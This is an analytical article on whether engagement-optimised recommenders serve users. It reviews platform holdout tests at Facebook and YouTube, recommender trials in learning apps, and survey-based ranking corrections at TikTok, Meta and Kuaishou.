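A careful team would look at visits as well as total activity, but the early fall in visits is tiny. If people open the app on an average of 10 days out of 14, with a standard deviation of 4 days, a test would need about 10 million users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.05%. To detect a fall of 2.4% with the same probability, it would need only about 4,400 per group.

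Companies can't run every test for two years. Cunningham and colleagues explain that finding the weights that maximise retention would take many large, long experiments. Companies can therefore test only a few combinations of weights. They could instead study ordinary usage data, but people who click more also differ in other ways that affect how often they return.

Managers may also refuse to accept an early loss. In Harvard Magazine's *Facebook’s Failures* (2024), Horwitz says that giving up 0.1% of daily active usage for a 30% reduction in misinformation was "dead on arrival" at Facebook. If such a loss would reverse within months, as it did when YouTube demoted trashy videos, refusing it hurts the company as well as its users. But the loss might not reverse for misinformation, because false stories often confirm what their readers already believe.

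### Chronological feeds keep fewer users

Platforms have repeatedly found that engagement-ranked feeds outperform chronological ones in the long run, so ranking by engagement does not always drive people away. Cunningham estimates that engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1–9% more daily active users over the long term, and 10–99% more time spent.

| Test of a chronological or partly chronological feed | Effect on use | Effect on content |
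|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018, about ten days | Time spent down 3% and still falling | 15% fewer views of political posts |
| Facebook, 2020, three months | Time spent down 20% | Share of views going to untrustworthy content up 70% |
| Instagram, 2020, three months | Time spent down 10% | Share of views going to untrustworthy content up 20% |
| Twitter, from 2016, results reported in 2022 | About 38% fewer impressions per day | "Marginally abusive" content about 8% more common |

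The 2020 experiments are much better documented than the tests at YouTube or the minimal integrity holdout, because researchers published them in the journal *Science*. The 2018 figures come from a leaked document.

The normal feeds on Facebook and Instagram combined engagement predictions with penalties for low quality. Moving people to a chronological feed changed both, so the results for untrustworthy content don't show that engagement ranking improves quality. To separate the effects, a company would need four groups of users, one for each combination of engagement ranking on or off and quality penalties on or off. The minimal integrity holdout is close to one of the missing groups, but it was part of a different experiment.

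Engagement can help retention even if clickbait hurts it. Cunningham shows how with a formula for the effect an item is expected to have on retention:

expected effect on retention = [(ρₑ − γρ_q) × engagement + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × quality] / (1 − γ²)

Here ρₑ is the correlation between engagement and the effect on retention, ρ_q is the correlation between quality and that effect, and γ is the correlation between engagement and quality. Engagement, quality and the effect on retention are each expressed in standard deviations from their average, and the formula assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution. If ρₑ is 0.4, ρ_q is 0.1 and γ is −0.5, for example, the formula simplifies to 0.6 × engagement + 0.4 × quality.

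| Invented post | Engagement | Quality | Expected effect on retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average post | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catchy but poor post | 2 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| Good post with some appeal | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

A chronological feed shows roughly average posts. Ranking by engagement alone picks the catchy post, which is better for retention than an average one, while ranking by both engagement and quality picks the good post. In this example, quality should get a large weight even though it correlates only weakly with retention, because a ranker that ignored it would keep picking posts of below-average quality.

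How well engagement works as a proxy also depends on the service. Cunningham quotes a 2015 paper in which Netflix engineers report that improvements in viewing time correlate strongly with improvements in retention. Netflix still checked cancellation rates when it compared algorithms. Cancelling a subscription is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction than using a free app slightly less often.

### The selection problem in Facebook's 2019 finding

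In that example, γ is negative, which means that more engaging posts tend to be worse. Facebook appeared to find this in 2019, when a data scientist compared predicted engagement with the company's internal quality score. Low-quality posts had significantly higher predicted engagement. Cunningham warns that it is unclear from the leaked document whether the analysis covered every available post or only those users saw.

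That distinction matters because the ranker had already selected posts for both engagement and quality. For example, a ranker might choose from 400 posts for which engagement and quality are unrelated, and show any post that does well on at least one.

| Type of post | Available | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, high engagement | 100 | 100 |
| High quality, low engagement | 100 | 100 |
| Low quality, high engagement | 100 | 100 |
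| Low quality, low engagement | 100 | 0 |

Among the available posts, half of the high-quality ones and half of the low-quality ones are highly engaging. Among the posts shown, half of the high-quality ones are highly engaging, but all of the low-quality ones are, because the ranker removed the low-quality posts that were not.

Selection can even reverse the relationship between quality and engagement. If 60% of high-quality posts and 40% of low-quality posts were highly engaging, the same filtering would leave the first figure at 60% but raise the second to 100%.

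The same problem affects a 2020 Facebook analysis, which found that users were less likely to call a post "good for the world" if it was among the 1–2% with the greatest reach. Reach depends partly on how the ranker has treated a post. This problem also complicates a disagreement between Facebook and YouTube. Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts get more engagement as they approach the limits of what the rules allow. In 2021, Goodrow responded to a similar suggestion by saying that YouTube had seen no evidence of this on average, and that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views than those saying it is round. But YouTube had been demoting borderline videos since 2019, which would reduce their views however appealing they were.

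The minimal integrity holdout doesn't settle the question either. When engineers remove quality terms, the ranker can select more engaging posts, so engagement should rise at first even if it is unrelated to quality. The 0.4% increase in impressions is therefore compatible with either a negative correlation between engagement and quality or no correlation.

Many participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop still believed the relationship was often negative, particularly for political and health content. A platform could check this by having raters score a random sample from the candidate pool, before any ranking, and comparing those scores with predicted engagement.

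### Tests disclosed in 2025 and 2026

A large holdout test on Instagram became public during Meta's antitrust trial in 2025. Meta had withheld Reels, its short videos, from a group of users. People who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often, and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Most Reels come from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, so this is strong evidence that recommended videos can increase retention as well as time spent.

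Visits also did not fall, and a fall is one of the warning signs of moreish content. But the test measured the effect of adding a whole new format, so it can't show whether Instagram would have kept more users by ranking those videos differently.

In another test disclosed at the trial, some Facebook users saw 20% more posts from friends in their feeds and others saw 20% fewer. Both groups spent virtually the same amount of time on Facebook, even though users tell Meta in surveys that they want more posts from friends. Either people want these posts less than they say, or time spent is a poor measure of what they value about them.

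Meta still uses holdouts to study harmful content, but the ones it describes publicly are much shorter than the two-year test. According to Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, updated on 9 March 2026, the company delays enforcement by at most seven days on a small sample of posts that violate its Community Standards. That may be long enough to measure how many people see such posts, but not whether seeing them makes people leave. The holdouts also exclude clickbait that doesn't violate those standards, such as some teasing headlines.

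## Trials of recommenders in learning apps

A learning app can test whether its recommendations help users learn, while an entertainment service has to infer the quality of its recommendations from users' behaviour. Trials in learning apps can therefore show more directly whether a recommender that increases use also serves users better. Few trials have measured both use and learning, and one of the best known measured only use.

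### Personalised stories in Freadom

Freadom is an app from the Indian company Stones2Milestones for children aged 3 to 12 who are learning to read in English. It offers short illustrated stories, usually followed by a quiz. Editors used to choose the same stories for every child in a school grade in the app's "Recommended Story" section. In *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2022) tested having software choose them instead.

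The software used collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar histories. It describes each child's tastes and each story's traits by a short list of numbers, which it learns from past reading. The prediction for one child and one story is:

predicted engagement = σ(constant + child's usual engagement + story's popularity + tastes × traits)

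The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The last term is large when the story has traits that the child tends to like. Without that term, every child would get the same ranking, with the most popular stories first.

Agrawal and colleagues agreed with the company on how to score engagement.

| What the child did with a story | Score |
|---|---|
| Finished it | 1.0 |
| Started it but did not finish | 0.5 |
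| Viewed the description only | 0.3 |
| Skipped it and viewed another story | 0 |

These numbers are like the weights in a value function, and just as debatable. Quiz answers don't count, and a child who opens four descriptions and reads nothing scores 1.2, more than a child who reads one story to the end.

The trial ran for two weeks, from 22 July to 4 August 2021. Agrawal and colleagues randomly assigned 7,750 users to see either the editors' picks or personalised ones. They included only users who had already interacted with at least 60 stories, because collaborative filtering needs a long history to work well. The results compare the two groups among the only 3,023 users who opened the app during the trial. Only 525 users viewed a story in the section that had changed.

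| Effect of personalisation (standard error in percentage points) | Recommended Story section | Whole app |
|---|---|---|
| Total engagement score | +60% (17) | +14% (7) |
| Stories finished | +78% (26) | +19% (8) |
| Estimated reading time | +87% (25) | +20% (9) |

The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the increase could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 93% in the section and from almost nothing to 28% across the app. The average child finished 2.25 stories in two weeks instead of 1.89, or about one extra story for every three children.

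The number of finished stories rose by even more than the total score, so children were not just browsing more descriptions. But the reading times are less informative than they look, because Agrawal and colleagues added up the company's estimates of how long each finished story takes to read instead of timing the children. A child who rushed to the last page would count the same as one who read every word.

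The increase across the whole app is also harder to explain than the increase in the section that changed. The average child's score rose by 0.52 points overall, but only 0.17 points came from that section. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better recommendations drew children to the app and away from other activities. That may be right, but some of the overall increase may be chance, since its standard error is 0.27 points and they found no significant difference in any other popular section.

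Children who had mainly read less popular stories gained the most, scoring 0.33 points higher in the section with personalised picks. The effect on other children was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference makes sense because an editor who chooses stories for a whole grade has to choose for the typical child.

The recommender got children to open more stories, but the average engagement score per story hardly changed. According to Agrawal and colleagues, children with personalised picks more often opened several stories in one session, and children tend to engage less with the later ones.

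Agrawal and colleagues did not measure learning. They say they would have preferred to optimise for it, but that it is hard to measure accurately and the results take longer to arrive. The company assumes that children who read more will learn more, which is reasonable for stories that educators have chosen. But the recommender may simply have picked easier stories. A short reading test at the end of the trial would have helped to rule that out.

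### How researchers usually judge educational recommenders

Freadom's trial is typical in not measuring learning. In *Learning Outcomes, Assessment, and Evaluation in Educational Recommender Systems*, Askarbekuly and Luković (2024) reviewed 28 papers, selected from 1,395 potentially relevant ones in three databases. The most common target was user ratings, which in some systems meant clicks. Only 12 of the papers targeted a measure related to learning.

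About a third of the papers assessed whether learners had achieved the intended outcomes, but fewer tested real students, because some of these papers used simulated learners or proposed a system without evaluating it. Only five used formal assessments such as course tests, mostly at universities, where the exams already existed. One paper evaluated its method on MovieLens film ratings.

Askarbekuly and Luković suggest that researchers copied their metrics, along with their algorithms, from entertainment and online shopping. Researchers may assume that relevant lessons keep learners engaged and that engaged learners learn more. But researchers who rely on this assumption can't tell a good lesson from a bad one that is equally engaging. Testing learners is also expensive, especially in apps without a set curriculum, and most public datasets record ratings and activity but not test results.

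The review covers only a small part of the field because it left out conference papers, where much computing research is published. Its figures are therefore a rough guide to how often researchers measure learning, and they don't cover what companies measure privately.

### How OBER calculates mastery

Askarbekuly and Luković then helped to build OBER, a system that records learning as routinely as other systems record clicks. *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* (Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of OBER in NamazApp, a mobile app that teaches beginners to perform Muslim prayer.

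An ordinary recommender's database contains learners, items and a record of who did what. OBER adds learning outcomes, such as knowing how to perform ablution, the ritual washing before prayer. Four kinds of link connect the data:

- Learners interact with items, and each interaction has a result, such as a quiz score.
- Items are aligned with outcomes. An item either "promotes" an outcome by teaching it or "verifies" it by testing it.
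- Broad outcomes divide into narrower ones. "Pray correctly" eventually leads to "performing ablution" and "ablution nullifiers", the things that make the washing invalid.
- Learners master outcomes, and each learner has a score for each outcome.

To set this up, Askarbekuly and colleagues first wrote out the outcomes, following the Hanafi school of Islamic law. A language model then proposed which items verified which outcomes, and the app's team checked and corrected the list. With those links in place, the software can calculate mastery from the ordinary usage logs:

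M(l, o) = the best result that learner l has achieved on any item that verifies outcome o, or 0 if the learner has tried none of them

T(l) = the sum of M(l, o) over all outcomes

The following invented results show how this works for one learner.

| Outcome | Results on items that verify it | Mastery |
|---|---|---|
| Performing ablution | 0.4 on an exercise, 0.9 on a quiz | 0.9 |
| Ablution nullifiers | 0.6 on a quiz | 0.6 |
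| Direction of prayer | None tried | 0 |
| Total | | 1.5 |

The formula uses only the learner's best result, so the poor result on the exercise has no effect. It also treats a learner who has never taken a quiz the same as one who got every question wrong. Askarbekuly and colleagues chose the best result to be generous, and note that a stricter version could use averages.

### More sessions but lower mastery

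For two weeks, Askarbekuly and colleagues randomly assigned 5,751 learners to one of three methods. The first group all got the same fixed sequence, designed by the app's team. The second got collaborative filtering, which recommended items that learners with similar histories had preferred. The third got knowledge-based recommendations, which used the "promotes" links to find items that teach the intended outcomes.

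| Method | Learners | Sessions per learner | Click-through rate | Total mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 1,856 | 6.16 | 30.3% | 0.390 |
| Fixed sequence | 1,963 | 5.63 | 30.3% | 0.464 |
| Knowledge-based | 1,932 | 5.02 | 30.1% | 0.421 |

Learners with collaborative filtering came back 9% more often than those with the fixed sequence, but their mastery was 16% lower. A team that judged the methods by sessions would therefore have chosen the one with the lowest mastery. Click-through rates were almost equal, so they would not have helped a team choose among the methods.

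The choice of metric matters even more when software acts on it automatically. In *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem*, Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues (2016) tested algorithms that quickly shift a game's players to whichever version is scoring best. They concluded that people must stay involved to make sure the algorithms optimise for the right metric.

Dividing average mastery by average sessions gives 0.084 per session for the knowledge-based method, 0.082 for the fixed sequence and 0.063 for collaborative filtering. By this rough measure, the knowledge-based method was the most efficient, but it also had the fewest sessions, so a company that tracks retention would rank it last.

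### How far to trust the mastery scores

Askarbekuly and colleagues give no margins of error for mastery. They say their sample was large enough to detect differences in engagement, but that a larger and longer experiment could find statistically significant differences between the methods. With groups of this size, the mastery gap of 0.074 between collaborative filtering and the fixed sequence would be significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of total mastery was below about 1.2. The standard deviation could be that low, since the average was less than 0.5, but total mastery is a sum over many outcomes, so a few very keen learners could push the standard deviation well above 1.2.

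The averages are also very low. If quiz results run from 0 to 1, the average total is less than half the maximum score on one quiz. Many learners had probably taken few quizzes or none, so the scores may reflect who took quizzes more than who understood the lessons.

Scoring each outcome by the learner's best result also rewards repeated attempts. If four quizzes test the same outcome, each with a single four-option question, a learner who guesses every time has a 68% chance of getting at least one right and so earning full marks for the outcome. This should have helped the learners with collaborative filtering, who had more sessions in which to try quizzes, yet they had the lowest mastery.

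A more serious problem is that the three groups may have taken different quizzes. If learners prefer reading articles to taking quizzes, collaborative filtering will recommend more articles. Learners in that group could then know as much as the others but score lower, because every outcome they weren't tested on counts as zero. The fixed sequence might also have given its learners easier quizzes.

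The lack of a test at the start matters less, because random assignment should have made the groups similar in what they already knew. A common test at the end would have been much more useful, especially if it included people who had stopped using the app. A better measure of mastery would also separate knowledge from persistence. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026), which analysed logs of learners' practice, measured mastery using only first attempts that learners made late in their studies and without help. Grouping learners by study strategy showed who kept practising but, on that measure, not who knew more.

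The NamazApp trial is therefore good evidence that a metric such as click-through can fail to reflect large differences in recorded mastery, but much weaker evidence that people learned less with collaborative filtering.

### A three-way comparison in Kenya

*The Impact of Different Personalisation Algorithms on Literacy and Numeracy* (Sun, Major and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of ordering lessons in EIDU, an app for pre-primary schools in Kenya. One group of children got lessons in an order that an algorithm had optimised for engagement, another got an order optimised for scores, and a third followed a sequence that experts had designed. The study used separate tests of literacy and numeracy, which avoided the problem of different quizzes.

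The comparison ran for three weeks in July 2023, and the final sample included 6,479 children in 1,509 classes. The three groups did not differ significantly in app use or in scores on either test, although the engagement group completed the most lesson units. On exercises within the app, the order that produced the best results varied by topic.

Children in the group given EIDU's engagement algorithm completed more units than the others, but they spent about as long on the app and did no better on the tests. They may have moved on from each unit sooner. If EIDU had counted only completed units, the algorithm would have looked like a clear success.

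The children had little time to benefit from a better order of lessons, so the test results don't show that the order is unimportant. EdTech Hub's *Algorithmic design in EdTech* (2024) reports that each class has one or two devices and that children use the app for an average of five minutes a day, which comes to about 75 minutes over three school weeks. Sharing a device may also explain why total use stayed the same. Children in a classroom have to pass the device on, while a child who enjoys a Freadom story at home can open another.

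### When engagement and learning rise together

The largest recent trial in which both improved took place at ten high schools in Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly split students on a five-month Python course into two halves. One half got practice problems in a fixed sequence, from easy to hard within each module. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. Everyone had the same lessons and the same AI chatbot for help.

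The algorithm works in a loop:

1. It keeps a set of guesses about the student's starting level, speed of learning and highest achievable level.
2. After each problem, it updates those guesses from the student's work. A language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and whether the student asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers.
3. It simulates many possible sequences of future problems and finds the one that leads to the best predicted performance.
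4. It gives the student the first problem in that sequence, and then starts again.

This process does not reward clicks or time spent, but students with the adaptive sequence still spent more time on the platform and made more attempts. They solved almost exactly the same number of problems as the other students, so they put more work into each one.

They also scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken in person without devices. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average student past about 6% of the others. The standard error is 0.067, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to nearly twice the estimate. Chung and colleagues equate the gain to six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students improve by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations a year. That conversion is doubtful for a beginners' course, because people who start from nothing usually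 learn much faster.

Beginners gained the most, at 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The results cover 770 of the 1,047 participants because Chung and colleagues excluded those who dropped out or cheated, among others. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. But all the students were working toward a certificate they could use in college applications, so they had a stronger reason to persist than most people who download a learning app.

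Chung and colleagues estimated how much of the gain came through engagement. Extra time and extra attempts could each account for essentially all of it. The researchers don't treat this as proof that engagement caused the gain, since nobody randomly assigned students to spend more time. Students may instead have kept working because they were learning more.

The trial also had no group whose recommender optimised for engagement. It therefore shows that a recommender aimed at mastery can increase engagement, but it did not test whether optimising for engagement would improve mastery. An app could easily raise engagement without improving mastery, for example by giving students badly worded problems that take more time and more attempts to solve.

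Smaller studies have also found that engagement and learning can rise together. In *One-Topic-Doesn't-Fit-All* (2025), people learning English read texts that matched their interests. Their average test score rose from 73 to 87 out of 100, and they reported more engagement than a group with standard texts. Some were still disappointed when a text wasn't what they had expected.

*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which personalised video recommendations improved engagement and learning among university students with moderate initial motivation. The earlier study was small, comparing 43 students with 59 others.

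In a five-week trial, Dai and colleagues had 121 high-school students use personalised physics recommendations. Low achievers who got AI-written hints improved considerably, by 0.67 standard deviations. But medium achievers who got ordinary workbook answers did worse. High achievers did not learn significantly more, and they became less able to manage their own studies. Designers who looked only at average scores could miss such differences.

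*SRLAgent* (2025), by contrast, reports a small experiment with a game-like learning tool in which the version people found more engaging produced a smaller average gain on the test. Neither the difference in engagement nor the difference in test gains was statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence.

The results of these trials differ partly because they measured engagement differently. The NamazApp trial counted sessions, which can increase without users learning more, since a session can consist of reading one easy article. The Taipei trial measured time and attempts on problems at a suitable level. This is close to what teachers mean by practice, and more of it should usually lead to more learning.

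### Why learners misjudge their own progress

If an app can't test learners and instead asks them which lessons helped most, their answers will often be wrong. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students in introductory university physics courses either to classes where they worked actively on the material or to lectures by experienced and highly rated instructors. Both groups got the same content and handouts. The students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less.

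A smooth lecture is easy to follow, and listeners can mistake that ease for understanding. In The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, Deslauriers says that students enjoy a lecture by a star lecturer but "an hour later, they're not going to remember it". Students in the active classes complained that these felt "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that struggling with the material is a sign of deep learning.

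Ratings from learners could therefore lead a recommender to favour polished videos over practice problems, even if the problems teach more. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self keeps watching although the reflective self knows better. Here, even a student who thinks carefully about which class was more useful can pick the wrong one.

Other studies suggest that the error is common but not universal. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% of students in classes with little group activity. That survey shows only an association, and most students in both kinds of class were positive.

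*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomised trial with the opposite result, in which medical students felt they had learned more from active sessions. The paper suggests that the topics may explain the difference, or that students with a degree and a year of medical school are better at judging their own learning. If experience is the reason, a learning app should be most cautious about ratings from beginners, who are often its main users.

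These studies compared whole classes and did not test a recommender. A learner may be better at judging a three-minute video than an hour of teaching. An app could check this by comparing learners' ratings of each lesson with their scores on a later test.

### Gaps in a curated pool are not clickbait drift

In the four main trials, staff or educators vetted the material. Freadom's stories came from the company's teaching team and from educational publishers. NamazApp's team designed its fixed sequence and checked which items tested which outcomes. EIDU's lessons followed the Kenyan curriculum. In Taipei, a language model drafted the practice problems, and teaching assistants reviewed them before students saw any.

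Nobody outside these organisations could attract more readers by uploading a lesson with a teasing title. If collaborative filtering did reduce mastery in NamazApp, it most likely recommended sound lessons in an unhelpful order, or too few exercises. The remedy would be to choose and order lessons by what they teach, rather than to improve their titles, and perhaps to refuse to launch a recommender that lowers mastery.

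These trials were also poorly suited to detecting drift. The Freadom trial lasted two weeks and the app updated its predictions once a week, so the recommender had little time to learn from the clicks it had caused. The Taipei trial lasted five months, but its algorithm was not designed to increase engagement. To detect drift, researchers would have to run an engagement-optimised group and a fixed-sequence group for a year or more, give each new intake of learners the same test, and check whether the gap in scores between the groups widened.

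The risks are greater where anyone can add lessons. On YouTube, a recommender that optimises engagement could fill a child's feed with videos that teach nothing, which were common in the viewing histories that Woods and colleagues studied. In an app that vets its lessons, the same recommender could recommend only real lessons. Trials in such apps may therefore underestimate how much learning is lost when an engagement-based recommender is used on a platform open to anyone's uploads.

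## Using survey answers to correct the ranking

An entertainment platform can't easily test whether a video benefited its viewers, but it can ask them. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", a spokeswoman told Fortune. It measures satisfaction partly with surveys. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already using surveys about individual items.

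Too few people answer surveys for a platform to rank videos by the answers alone, so it trains a model to predict what each user would say about each video and ranks partly by those predictions.

### From a question to a ranking score

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok does this. The method has four steps:

1. Show a question about a recent video to a small sample of viewers.
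2. Estimate how likely each viewer was to answer, and give more weight to answers from people who rarely respond.
3. Train a model on the weighted answers to predict the answer for any user and any video.
4. Add the prediction to the value function, with a weight of its own.

TikTok asks viewers whether they liked a video, and offers "I like it", "I don't like it" and a neutral option. A second survey asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok, and anyone who objects can choose a reason, such as that it is hateful, spammy or uninteresting. Because TikTok picks whom to ask, the sample depends less on the small group of very active users who produce most likes and comments.

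The second step matters because keen users answer surveys more often and may also be easier to please. If TikTok showed a survey to 1,000 regular and 1,000 occasional viewers, more of the answers would come from the regular viewers.

| Viewers | Chance of answering | Share who liked the video | Answers | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 10% | 80% | 100 | 10 |
| Occasional | 2% | 40% | 20 | 50 |

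Of the 120 people who answer, 88 (73%) liked the video, but the true figure for all 2,000 viewers is 60%. To recover it, TikTok divides each answer by the probability that the viewer would respond. Regular viewers are five times as likely to respond as occasional viewers, so an occasional viewer's answer counts five times as much. The weighted total is 1,200 likes out of 2,000, or 60%.

This correction assumes that people who answer feel much the same as similar people who don't. If the occasional viewers who hated the video closed the app before the question appeared, even the weighted figure would be too high. Large weights also let a handful of people sway the result. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a study with the Chinese video app Kuaishou, therefore limits how much any one answer can count.

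Google researchers addressed the same problem in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that this bias also affects experiments, because random assignment doesn't make people answer. A new ranker could appear to raise satisfaction merely by changing who responds.

At TikTok, the correction helped the model tell disliked videos from the rest. Given one disliked video and one other, it picked out the disliked one 77% of the time, up from 74%. Among the quarter of users least likely to answer the survey, the figure rose more, from 71% to 86%, though TikTok could check this only on those who did answer.

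With the prediction added, the value function becomes:

score = w₁ × P(survey answer 1) + w₂ × P(survey answer 2) + … + the usual engagement terms

Each P is the predicted chance of a particular answer, and a prediction such as "I don't like it" would presumably get a negative weight. In the gallium example, a heavy weight on clicks gave the video with the teasing title a score of 2.4 and the one with the plain title 1.6. Suppose the model predicts that 30% of viewers would be satisfied with the teasing video and 80% with the plain one. Adding satisfaction with a weight of 2 changes the scores to 3.0 and 3.2, so the plain video ranks first. But if the model can barely distinguish the two and predicts 50% and 60%, the weight would have to exceed 8 to change the order.

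### Meta's survey about interests

In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey model for Facebook Reels. Every day, Facebook asks a random sample of viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers weight the answers to correct for non-response, convert them to yes or no, and train a small model on them.

Meta compared the model with the rules it had previously used to infer people's interests.

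| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of predicted matches that viewers confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of true matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Viewers said they were not interested in more than half of the videos that the old rules labelled a match. More than a third of the matches the new model predicts are still wrong.

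Facebook's ranker now gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure for it, and doesn't state the test's length or margins of error. Meta trained the ranker to do well on the same survey question, so the improvement in ratings is less impressive than it looks. A different question, such as whether people regretted watching, would have been a more independent check.

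The survey model's inputs are the main ranker's predictions of engagement, such as likes and watch time, along with some new features. It therefore partly reweights engagement signals, using weights that come from people's survey answers instead of an engineer's judgement. If two videos have identical inputs, the model gives them the same score, even if one disappoints people.

Asking users whether a video matches their interests also does little to identify clickbait. A chemistry enthusiast could truthfully answer that the teasing gallium video matches their interests "a great deal", even if it never explains why the metal melts.

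### Asking people whether they will come back

*Retentive Relevance*, a paper by another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media, compared that question with two others. The team collected answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. The new question was how likely people were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this".

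The researchers then built a model to predict whether each person would come back to watch videos the next day. The model used four weeks of the person's past activity as well as the current day's. They checked whether adding one survey answer improved its predictions.

| Survey answer added to the model | Number of answers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 78.0% |
| Likely to return for more posts like this | 63,708 | 83.0% |
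| Video was worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| Video matches your interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. This is in slight tension with Meta's claim that its interest survey improved retention. But both findings could be right, because one answer may be a poor guide to a person's plans even if thousands of slightly better recommendations bring people back.

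The question about returning also has an unfair advantage, because it comes close to asking people for the outcome the model has to predict. Someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" whatever the video was. The model's data on past activity should remove some, but not all, of this effect.

Bakhshi and colleagues trained a second model to predict the survey answers and used it to adjust the ranking. If the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost. Below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to the shortfall, so a video at 0.18 loses ten times as much as one at 0.36. Videos in between keep their scores. They set the upper threshold so that 80% of boosts would be correct, but accepted 60% for demotions, so about four in ten demoted videos would have got a favourable answer.

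In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. That is about three extra sessions in 10,000, and the true effect could be close to zero. Complaints fell by more, with reported content down 1.36% and "not interested" feedback down 2.6%. (The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only a percentage makes sense for sessions.) Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks can't establish long-run value, and in Facebook's holdout without quality terms, an early gain did turn into a loss.

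### Training the ranker itself on the answers

At Kuaishou, the survey appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it click on it. The app therefore gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views. If engineers simply mixed these answers into the training data, the answers would have little effect because clicks and watch times would far outnumber them.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called EASQ to prevent this. EASQ adds a small set of parameters to the ranker and trains them only on survey answers, using pairs of videos in which users found one satisfying and the other not. The main ranker can use the output of these parameters but can't overwrite them. A further training objective, adapted from a technique for teaching language models human preferences,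 trains the main ranker to put the satisfying video first. The app then ranks videos by the main ranker's score alone, so the value function needs no separate survey term.

Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of the app. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1% respectively. Watch time rose by about half a percent, and a seven-day measure of retention rose by 0.04%.

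EASQ may miss much of the disappointment that clickbait causes, because Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Anyone who realises that the cover image was misleading and swipes away after three seconds never gets the question. In the Retentive Relevance study, by contrast, the survey could appear after any recommended video, including one the user had skipped.

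In *Uncertainty as Remedy* (July 2026), Shao, Yu and colleagues try to find where behaviour is a poor guide to satisfaction, a mismatch they call "satisfaction label bias". They noticed that behavioural signals often conflict, as when a video gets a click but little watch time. Their model gives each video a score and an estimate of how uncertain that score is, which is high when the signals disagree. Training then gives more weight to the uncertain cases, because the ranker would learn too little from them if every comparison counted equally.

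Shao and colleagues tested the idea on past data, treating Kuaishou's survey answers as the truth. Across 3 million samples, the model's uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the gap between rankings based on behaviour and rankings based on the survey. Adding the method to EASQ put a video that the user had called satisfying in the top five 91% of the time, up from 82%. Watch time and retention rose slightly in the seven-day live test, but the paper doesn't report whether users' survey answers improved.

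The method should suit clickbait that people abandon quickly, because the high number of clicks conflicts with the short watch time. It is less likely to help with videos that are padded or leave people wanting more. If people click, watch to the end and come back, the signals are all positive, and the model's confidence will be high even if viewers wish they had stopped.

### Weak predictions and easy questions

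One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation in those answers. Such predictions can still help a ranker that chooses from hundreds of items. If both quantities follow a bell curve, answers for videos with predictions two standard deviations above the mean would average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. But the ranker will often be wrong about individual videos, and several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects and users than for others.

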